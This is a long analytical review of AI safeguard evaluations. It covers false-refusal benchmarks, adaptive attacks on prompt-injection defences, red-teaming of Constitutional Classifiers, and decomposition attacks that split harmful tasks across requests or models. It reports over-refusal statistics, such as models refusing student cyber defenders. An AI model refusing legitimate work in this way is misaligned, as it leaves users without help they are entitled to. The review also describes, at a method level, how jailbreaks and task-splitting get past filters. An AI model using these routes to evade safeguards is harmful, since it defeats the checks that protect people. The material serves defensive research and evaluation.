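Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 109 of the 500 harmless prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused seven and DeepSeek-R1 refused three. The difference between Claude and the other two is far too large to be chance, but Gemini and DeepSeek differ by only four prompts.

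Each row of the table is a different model, and its developer chose how strict to make it. The rows run from strict models at the top to permissive ones at the bottom, which looks a little like a trade-off frontier, but the pattern shows what developers had achieved and chosen by 2025. If two companies have equally good models and one company is more cautious, their results will show a trade-off even if better training could improve both models on both measures. To find the frontier of a single model, researchers have to vary how strict that model is and keep everything else the same.

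Even this pattern has exceptions, since Llama 3.1 70B did better than Mixtral and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two errors across their 21 models, so the apparent strength of the trade-off also depends on which models and prompts researchers choose.

Comparisons within one company are somewhat more informative, since its successive models probably have more in common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gave much more harmful help, as one would expect if Anthropic had mainly made it less strict. Claude Opus 4 then had few false refusals and a fairly low risk score, which suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low risk score did not require its high false-refusal rate.

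The results for OpenAI are less encouraging because its reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, had lower risk scores than its GPT models but refused more harmless prompts. Knight and colleagues think deliberative alignment may explain the lower risk scores. If so, the method lowered risk on this test without reducing false refusals, whereas OpenAI had reported improvements in both on other tests. However, the two series of models differ in more than their safety training.

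Knight and colleagues also calculated the risk score for an attacker who sends each harmful prompt to whichever model gives the most harmful answer. It was 89.0, compared with 78.05 for DeepSeek-R1 alone. Claude's strictness would have hardly hindered an attacker with access to all these models, while Claude's legitimate users still faced all of its false refusals.

### Scores of current models

Developers now publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave results for harmful and harmless prompts that cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic counted a harmful prompt as a failure if the answer helped with the harm, and a harmless one if the model declined to engage with it. It tested the models once with no system prompt, as software developers can use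 them, and once with the system prompt of its own chat service, claude.ai:

| Model | Missed attacks, no system prompt | False refusals, no system prompt | Missed attacks, claude.ai | False refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

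On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 had lower rates of false refusals and harmful answers than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It missed about as many attacks as its predecessor, Fable 5, but refused fewer harmless prompts. A company that got both error rates below half a percent would gain very little on this test by making its model stricter or more lenient.

Each model still shows a small trade-off. The claude.ai system prompt, which includes safety instructions, reduced missed attacks and increased false refusals for all four models. Fable 5.1's missed attacks fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while its false refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%, a trade-off most developers would gladly accept.

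The 5.33% also depends on how strictly answers are graded. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 missed more attacks than Opus 5 mainly because of how it answered questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counts such answers as failures, even though many of them actively discouraged drug use. A doctor who works with addicts might well consider some of them correct.

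Newer models have not improved on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests but missed slightly more attacks than Opus 5, again mainly on illegal drugs. When Fable 5.2 followed in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its harmlessness scores had declined somewhat, though most remained very high. He suspected that the grading was often wrong and the model right. When models make so few errors, disagreements about what counts as an error can affect scores as much as differences between the models do.

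These figures describe the models without the safeguard classifiers that Anthropic adds for the public. Those classifiers can therefore block a Fable 5.1 user's request even though the model itself refused none of the harmless prompts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. That count includes blocks of harmful requests, so it does not measure false refusals.

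### Who counts as an ordinary user

The harmless prompts in a test represent only some legitimate users, so the results may not apply to others. Most of the harmless prompts in *FORTRESS* are requests for historical or educational information. Knight and colleagues left out offensive hacking, partly because they could not separate its harmful uses from its legitimate ones. That is sensible for a test that needs clear answers, but it leaves out people whose legitimate work looks like an attack.

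Security professionals are the obvious example. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 interactions with AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from the defenders, so every refusal was a false refusal. The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, and some of their other answers were too vague to act on. The rates varied greatly by task:

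| Defensive task | False refusals |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The students were ordinary users in that they had no bad intentions and were not trying to get around any safeguards. A false-refusal rate of a fraction of a percent on general prompts would have been a poor guide to their chances of getting help.

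The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload". Campbell concludes that the models react to surface vocabulary before intent. Röttger and colleagues similarly thought in 2023 that single words were triggering refusals. The zero for log analysis fits this explanation, since log analysis involves little such vocabulary. But a request containing the word "exploit" is also more likely to be for something an attacker could use. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to ask for exactly the same help with and without the suspicious words.

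The study also included no requests from attackers, so it shows that these models often refused defenders but not how many attackers they would have refused. A model that refused 43.8% of these requests might stop nearly every attacker, or it might be bad at telling attackers from defenders, and the remedy would differ between the two cases.

Rewriting requests without their statements of authorization reduced the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell had expected students who stated their authorization to get more help, and interprets this to mean that models treat a claim of permission as confirmation that the task is dangerous.

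This may be rational, though it is unfair to the students, whose claims were true. By the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a claim of authorization should make a model less suspicious only if legitimate users make it more often than attackers do. Attackers can easily type the same words, and they may have more reason to. Campbell recommends giving systems information about authorization separately, instead of relying on what the user writes in the prompt.

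Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 suggest that this area remains difficult for newer models. When the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer without the extra safeguards, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A lower threshold for helping would be expected to produce this pattern, although the comparison is again between different models. Both kinds of error have almost vanished on general prompts, but they are harder to reduce together when defenders and attackers ask for similar help.

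### Harmful prompts that stay the same

Harmful prompts in a fixed test set can use deceptive tactics. The experienced testers who wrote prompts for Knight and colleagues in March and April 2025 first tried such tactics on several leading models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were each the target for about a fifth of the prompts, and other developers' models were the targets for the rest. This spread makes the comparison fairer, since a prompt may work best on models similar to the one its writer practised on.

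But the prompts stayed the same after the testers had finished. The developer of a model released a year later has had a year to study the tricks in them, and can even train on the published prompts. Knight and colleagues kept a second set private to guard against this. That prevents a model from learning the particular prompts, but it does not add the new tactics that attackers would try against that model.

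Anthropic's tests of longer conversations are more flexible, because an AI model plays the user and can react to each answer as it gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful. But Anthropic's experts write down the user's character, aims and tactics beforehand, so the simulated user has less freedom than an attacker who can look for a new tactic whenever one fails.

The harmful prompts in a fixed test go out of date faster than the harmless ones, because attackers search for a model's mistakes and legitimate users do not. Averaging over the harmful prompts gives no extra weight to the ones that attackers would choose.

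Suppose a model helps with 47 of the 10,000 harmful prompts in a test, a missed-attack rate of 0.47%. An attacker who finds one of the 47 has no reason to send any of the 9,953 that fail. If that prompt works reliably and other attackers copy it, the model could miss nearly every real attack while its test score stayed at 0.47%.

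## Attacks designed against a particular defence

A realistic test of a defence has to include a search for prompts that get past it. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in this way. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

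### Twelve published defences

Some of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, and some put a separate filter before or after the model. Others plant a secret signal in the system and check whether an attack has disturbed that signal.

Nasr and colleagues tested two of the defences against jailbreaks and ten against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. Here the user is the victim, not the attacker, but the defence still has to tell harmful text from harmless text and can make the same two errors.

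The attacks were of four types: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to test it. More than 500 people took part in the human red-teaming, a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Attacks succeeded far more often than in earlier tests. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, but automated search found at least one working attack within 800 tries for 96% of tasks. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that change the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95% under automated search. Circuit breaking, which had stopped most attacks in Lu and colleagues' comparison, failed on every harmful task that Nasr and colleagues tried.

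Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. Automated search broke a defence called MELON in 76% of tasks without any information about it, and in 95% once the attacker could use the published description.

People were better attackers than the automated search. Together, the competitors broke all 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the search broke 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%. Most single attempts in the competition failed, however. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defence MELON cut the share of successful attempts from 11.1% to 0.4%. At that rate, a competitor who keeps trying can still expect about one success in 250 attempts.

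These were stronger attackers than most companies will face. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, and in attacks on filters they gave the search access to the filter's confidence in each decision. They wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort it takes. Even so, the effort was often small. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 14 to 46 with one.

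### Lost security and lost usefulness

A high attack success rate shows that a claimed gain in security was false, but it does not show a trade-off between security and usefulness. A defence that stops no attacks and refuses no harmless requests provides no security, but it does not make the system less useful to ordinary users. To find a trade-off, researchers have to measure how the system they attack handles harmless requests.

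Nasr and colleagues did this for some of the defences against prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent carries out simulated tasks such as handling email and travel bookings, and recorded how many of the users' ordinary tasks the agent completed. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
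|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The filter PIGuard gave the most protection, cutting the success of adaptive search by 29 percentage points, but it also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 35 points. PromptGuard, another filter, stopped almost no attacks, though it had little effect on ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their small advantage if developers adjusted them to block only an acceptable amount of harmless text.

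PIGuard and MELON had perfect results against the fixed attack. A developer who saw only those results might have accepted the loss of usefulness in exchange for what looked like complete security.

In one exception to this pattern, Spotlighting cut the success of adaptive search against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, while the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. The drop may be partly luck, because results varied a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues also expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. Fixed attacks can reveal little even about a model with no added defence. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but adaptive search succeeded in 75% of tasks.

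### Adaptive attacks on recent Claude models

Fixed disguises now almost always fail against the strongest models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. Fixed disguises worked in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Adaptive search, in which another AI model revised each prompt after seeing the response, got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 8.5% of the requests and from Fable 5 on 5.0%.

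The figures for fixed disguises count six attempts per request, one for each disguise, whereas the figures for adaptive search count a whole search as one attempt. Even if all 80 successes of fixed disguises against Opus 4.8 had involved different requests, they would cover only about 1% of requests, a far smaller share than adaptive search did.

Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under adaptive search largely because it declined to answer more often. Across the attacks that Franco used on both models and on the later Fable 5.1, Fable 5 responded to 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. When the models did respond to an adaptive search, the attack succeeded about equally often against both (9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8).

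Declining is the right response to a harmful request, so this is not in itself a trade-off. Fable 5 separates harmful from harmless requests better than Opus 4.8 if it declines because it recognizes attacks, but it is only stricter if it declines anything that looks odd. Franco's study included no harmless requests, so its results fit both explanations. In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5 refused almost no harmless requests, but most ordinary prompts don't look like jailbreaks.

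In Anthropic's fixed tests on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 was about as safe as Fable 5 and had fewer false refusals. In Franco's tests, however, a single persuasive rewording that the attacker could not revise succeeded 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% against Fable 5. Across persuasion and adaptive search combined, Fable 5.1 failed three times as often as Fable 5.

Fable 5.1 missed more of Franco's attacks than Fable 5 did, which could happen if a developer reduced false refusals by making the model more lenient towards requests with a plausible excuse. But some of the difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer AI model to attack Fable 5.1 than to attack Fable 5. Franco's tests also left out the claude.ai system prompt, and Fable 5.1 had also missed more attacks than Fable 5 when Anthropic tested them without it.

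### Training a model against its attackers

Developers can respond to adaptive attacks by training the model on the prompts that got past its defences. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether this can work without making the model refuse harmless requests.

*The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* pitted an attacker against a defender over several rounds. In each round, the attacker looked for prompts that worked and the defender trained on them. Within three rounds, the attack success rate had fallen enough to meet the study's threshold for safety. But models trained against only one family of attacks still failed more than 10% of the time against other families.

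The researchers then trained models against several attack families at once and varied the share of harmless examples in the training data. They judged each model on direct safety, refusals of harmless requests and robustness across attack families. No mix they tried produced a model that passed on all three.

The usual pair of scores, for harmful and harmless prompts, would therefore not have been enough. The study found that models that were not robust would have passed on two of the three possible pairs of measures. It recommends that developers report all three measures together and list the families of attack they trained against.

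This is closer to evidence of a real trade-off than a high attack success rate alone, because the study measured false refusals in models under attack. But the researchers tried a limited number of data mixes with one training method, and a better method might produce a model that passes with the same data. Whether a model passes also depends on where the researchers set the pass marks.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two small Llama models to resist jailbreaks and tested them on harmless prompts written in the form of a jailbreak. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced false refusals, but even with the best mix, the 8-billion-parameter model still refused 30–51% of these prompts and the 3-billion-parameter model 52–72%. The models seem to have learned partly to refuse the form of an attack, regardless of the request inside it.

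Few ordinary users write prompts like that, so a model could have this problem and still do well on a standard test. Novelists, teachers who run role-play exercises and people who test AI systems may write them more often. If a model relies on the familiar forms of jailbreak to recognise attacks, an attacker who avoids those forms gets past it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has got much better results by training separate safeguard classifiers for a narrow set of dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original system, which starts from a constitution, a list of rules for what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. AI models use the rules to write many harmful and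 harmless examples, including translations, rewordings and jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from these.

One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer while the model is writing it and can stop the answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon. Suppose a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a technique that works for one step will probably work for the others.

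To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, the most successful participant got six questions answered, using several jailbreaks.

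These adaptive attackers knew the design of the system, could revise their attacks and learned which of their answers had passed. However, the version they attacked would have refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. The test shows what classifiers can stop, but no company could offer the public a filter that strict.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that refused far fewer harmless requests. They added many more examples of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds. On a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when its rules covered all the weapons in the earlier test.

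This was a large improvement, but the attacks used to measure it were not adapted to the improved system. People had written some of the prompts to beat the early version. The 2025 results therefore show strong resistance to adaptive attackers in a system with very many false refusals, and strong resistance to fixed attacks in a system with few. They do not show a single system that combines few false refusals with strong resistance to adaptive attackers.

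### Reading the answer together with the request

An earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to read requests and another to read answers, and attackers in tests found ways to exploit this separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which judges an answer together with the request that led to it.

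A toy example shows why this helps. An assistant must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A reader proposes a game in which flowers stand for the suspects, and the assistant replies that the tulips did well this year. The reply alone seems to be about gardening, and the request alone shows that there is a game but not what the reader will learn from it. Anyone who reads both can identify the murderer.

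Suppose half of harmless users play such games and get replies unrelated to tulips, while the other half ask about gardening and get replies about tulips. Every attacker plays the game and gets a reply about tulips. A classifier that recognizes only games, or only tulips, has to block half of the harmless users to stop the attackers. A classifier that reads the whole exchange can block only the games that lead to replies about tulips, which stops every attacker and no harmless user.

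Reading the answer as well as the request helps a small classifier partly because it has less computing power than the model. An ideal reader who knew the model could predict its likely answer from the request alone. A small classifier can't, but the answer shows how the more capable model interpreted the request. Access to the answer therefore narrows the gap between filters and models that Ball and colleagues' theorems rely on.

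An exchange classifier helps against disguises, but not against attackers who send the same requests as professionals.

### Fewer vulnerabilities without more refusals

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs, including their own version of the older one. Red-teamers again tried to get answers to forbidden questions about weapons, this time eight of them, for rewards of up to $25,000–35,000. A serious vulnerability was an attack that answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The results were:

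| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (older design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

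The two-stage system checks all traffic with a classifier that needs little computing power and passes about 10% to a better one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not inconvenience the user. The production system uses a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, for the first stage. For suspicious exchanges, it combines the probe's score with a classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do, so combining them separates harmful from harmless exchanges better.

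Cunningham and colleagues compared the older design with the exchange classifier by setting both to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With false refusals held at the same level, red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about half as often. It also refused less on Anthropic's real traffic. These results are consistent with the frontier having moved outward, and the red-teamers were free to adapt their attacks.

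The numbers of vulnerabilities are small, however. If the first two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. By the same calculation, a result this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because queries from one attacker are not independent. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

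Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions also became harder to find. Four got the older system to answer every question with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody found one for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests, so the fall in that comparison was about a third. The two older figures may differ partly because the 2025 study counted conversations, which can contain several requests, while the 2026 study counted individual requests.

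The true rate of false refusals may be even lower than 0.05%, because some of the refused requests probably came from people who wanted help with weapons. Whichever older figure one uses, adaptive attackers found fewer vulnerabilities and ordinary users had no more refusals. There may still be a small trade-off between the production system and the two-stage system, since the production system refused slightly more requests and had fewer vulnerabilities per query, but one vulnerability against five is too few to tell.

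### How disguises reduce the value of answers

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much a disguise degrades the model's answers. They applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right with no attack, 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other.

The questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. One attack therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about half. An attacker who got past the classifiers this way would have a much less competent assistant, and an attacker without expertise might not notice its mistakes.

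The early red-teaming results also support this. Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the attackers' prompts to a model with no safety training and no classifiers. Only about 16% of the prompts produced a harmful answer with enough detail to count. They think many attackers, in trying to get past the safeguards, had changed the meaning of their questions so much that even a fully cooperative model would not have told them what they wanted.

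How much capability the model loses depends on the attack, which worries Cunningham and colleagues. If one disguise preserves half of the model's advantage over guessing, an undiscovered one may preserve nearly all of it. The science test also used harmless questions with definite answers. The loss could affect a practical project more than it affected the test, because the project needs many correct answers in a row, or less, because the attacker can ask again and check the answers against other sources.

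### Biologists, chemists and better-resourced attackers

The refusal rates cover all of Anthropic's users, few of whom ask about dangerous biology or chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for their main comparison using general conversations from WildChat, not requests from biologists.

Both studies give some evidence that false refusals affect scientists more than other users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The production system runs a further check with a classifier before it refuses anything, which may correct many of these mistakes, but the refusal rate on all traffic cannot show how many remain.

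The narrow subject also makes the classifiers' task easier. Most people never ask for anything close to instructions for a chemical weapon, so a classifier can block even loosely related requests and affect few people. The same approach would cause many more false refusals in computer security, where defenders routinely make the same requests as attackers.

The red-teaming results also depend on who was attacking. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, later found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers automatically for about $330 in queries (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, February 2026).

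The attack requires skill and time despite its low price. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and smaller budgets.

The attack also needed about 660,000 queries, and AISI sent them from accounts that were exempt from bans. On a normal account, so many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban. Bans mainly hinder the search for a jailbreak, since someone who obtained a finished one from its inventor would need far fewer queries.

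AISI thinks that better classifiers may not be enough to stop such attacks if the classifiers judge each exchange separately, and it recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. A long search for a jailbreak looks very different from ordinary use, even when its individual queries look ordinary. A company that detects the search can stop it without refusing more requests from biologists and chemists.

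## Experiments that split a harmful task into harmless requests

Patterns across requests matter even more when an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless requests. Unlike a jailbreak, a decomposition attack doesn't require the model to give a forbidden answer, so even a filter that classified every individual request correctly would let it through.

Suppose the detective novel in the earlier example has eight suspects, and the reader asks three questions, about the wedding, the house and the village. If each answer rules out half of the remaining suspects, only one is left after the third. But many other readers ask the same questions because they have lost track of the plot.

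### Harm as information gained

Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure what the attacker learns instead of whether any single answer breaks a rule. Their score is q × log(q/p), where p is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the attack and q is the confidence afterwards. An attacker who goes from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98 (using natural logarithms). One who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% also becomes nine times as confident but scores only about 0.02, because they still don't know the answer.

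In the experiments, the attacker was a small open-weight model that could ask a much larger model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, up to six questions. The larger model had filters on both requests and answers. The forbidden questions were 744 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, each flagged by at least one safeguard classifier.

The attacker learned more on average from decomposition than from PAIR, an automated jailbreak, and it triggered the filters less often. On one biology question, its confidence in the right answer rose from 10% to 98.5% after it asked three harmless questions.

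Decomposition did not always work with these 2024 models. The attacker sometimes wrote questions that made no sense without the original question, and some purely factual questions probably could not be split into useful parts. Glukhov and colleagues expect open-weight models to get better at splitting tasks.

### The cost of a guarantee

A developer might want to guarantee that no attacker learns much, however they split their questions. Suppose a defence ensures that each answer leaks at most ε of information about any forbidden subject. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers then leak at most k × ε, plus a term for dependence between the answers, which is zero in simple cases. To keep the total below a fixed limit this way, the developer has to divide the limit by the number of questions an attacker can ask.

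In the detective example, an answer that halves the number of suspects gives one bit of information, and three bits identify the murderer. To guarantee that nobody learns more than one bit from three questions, the developer must limit each answer to a third of a bit. A reader who just wants to know who attended the wedding will therefore get a vague reply.

A further theorem limits how useful such a defence can be to harmless users. Roughly, the most a user can learn from an answer is ε plus whatever is separate from the forbidden knowledge. Someone who asks for a cake recipe loses nothing, but a vaccine researcher whose question overlaps almost entirely with a forbidden one can learn little more than ε.

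The theorem proves this trade-off for defences that guarantee a limit on leakage against every attacker they cover. It does not show how much usefulness a defence would lose if it stopped most attackers but not all. The calculation for several questions also assumes that the defence cannot use earlier conversations. An assistant that remembered them could answer the question about the wedding in full and refuse only the few readers who went on to ask the other two.

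### Combining a strong model with a weak one

An attacker can split a harmful task between models. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the easy part to a weaker model that often complies.

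In one experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a secure program, and the weak model then added the flaw. In another, the attacker wanted scripts for hacking, and the weak model wrote them with the help of the strong model's solutions to related harmless problems. Some of the success rates, as a share of tasks, were:

| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Both together |
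|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a flaw | Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Program with a flaw | Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Program with a flaw | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

These models are now old. GPT-4, rather than security experts, graded the results, but a few grading errors can't explain a rise from 3.3% to 42.7%.

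Each figure for a single model is the better result from two methods, one of which was to split the task and have the same model do both parts. Splitting alone therefore achieved little, and the gain came from combining models with different strengths. The weak model still needed some ability, since Llama 2 13B usually failed even when it started from a good program.

Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned strong model could help attackers in this way. The strong model received a request for a secure program, the same request an honest programmer would send. This is a *matched harmless request*, a legitimate user's request for the same capability that an attacker needs. A company that sees only that request cannot stop the attacker without refusing honest programmers too.

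### Questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong

An attacker needs to split a harmful question only if a strong model won't answer it directly and a weak model can't answer it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, point out that many tests use questions that fail one of these conditions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the collection from which Glukhov and colleagues had chosen theirs.

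Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions to make them more dangerous, then filtered thousands of the results. They kept a question only if several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, a Claude Sonnet model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four out of five runs. About 1% passed, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. No expert checked the answers, so the set could include questions on which all the strong models made the same mistake.

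The attacker in the main test was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which could make 12 calls to a strong model for each question. The table compares asking the strong model directly with the best of four jailbreaks and with an improved form of decomposition. It gives the share of questions that the attacker got right:

| Strong model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
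| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its clearest advantage against GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. One would expect this if developers have become better at recognizing disguised requests but can't do much about requests that need no disguise.

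However, the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates how much GPT-5 helped. The 1.3% is low because refusals count as wrong answers, although an attacker whose question is refused can still guess. When Qwen split the questions and answered all the parts itself, it got 28–33% right, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points.

GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so it did not treat many of them as harmless. Finding out whether it was recognizing attacks or just avoiding the subject would require sending it similar questions from biology students.

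Attackers with better models of their own sometimes gained nothing from GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, got 73% of the questions right with or without it. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 34% to 71%, partly because it had refused some of the questions when asked directly. Blocking the harmless parts of a task would hardly hinder an attacker who already has a capable model that doesn't refuse.

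### Agents that carry out the parts

Decomposition can also get an AI agent to do something harmful, as hackers showed in a real 2025 espionage campaign. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a test of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, shared files and a chat system. The tasks include stealing data, committing financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each agent received every task once whole and once split into about six smaller tasks. The researchers cleared the conversation after each smaller task so the agent could not remember the earlier ones.

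Three safeguard classifiers, each judging the small tasks one at a time, rated about 97% of them harmless. The results for six of the seven agents were:

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Full success, whole task | Full success, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
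| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

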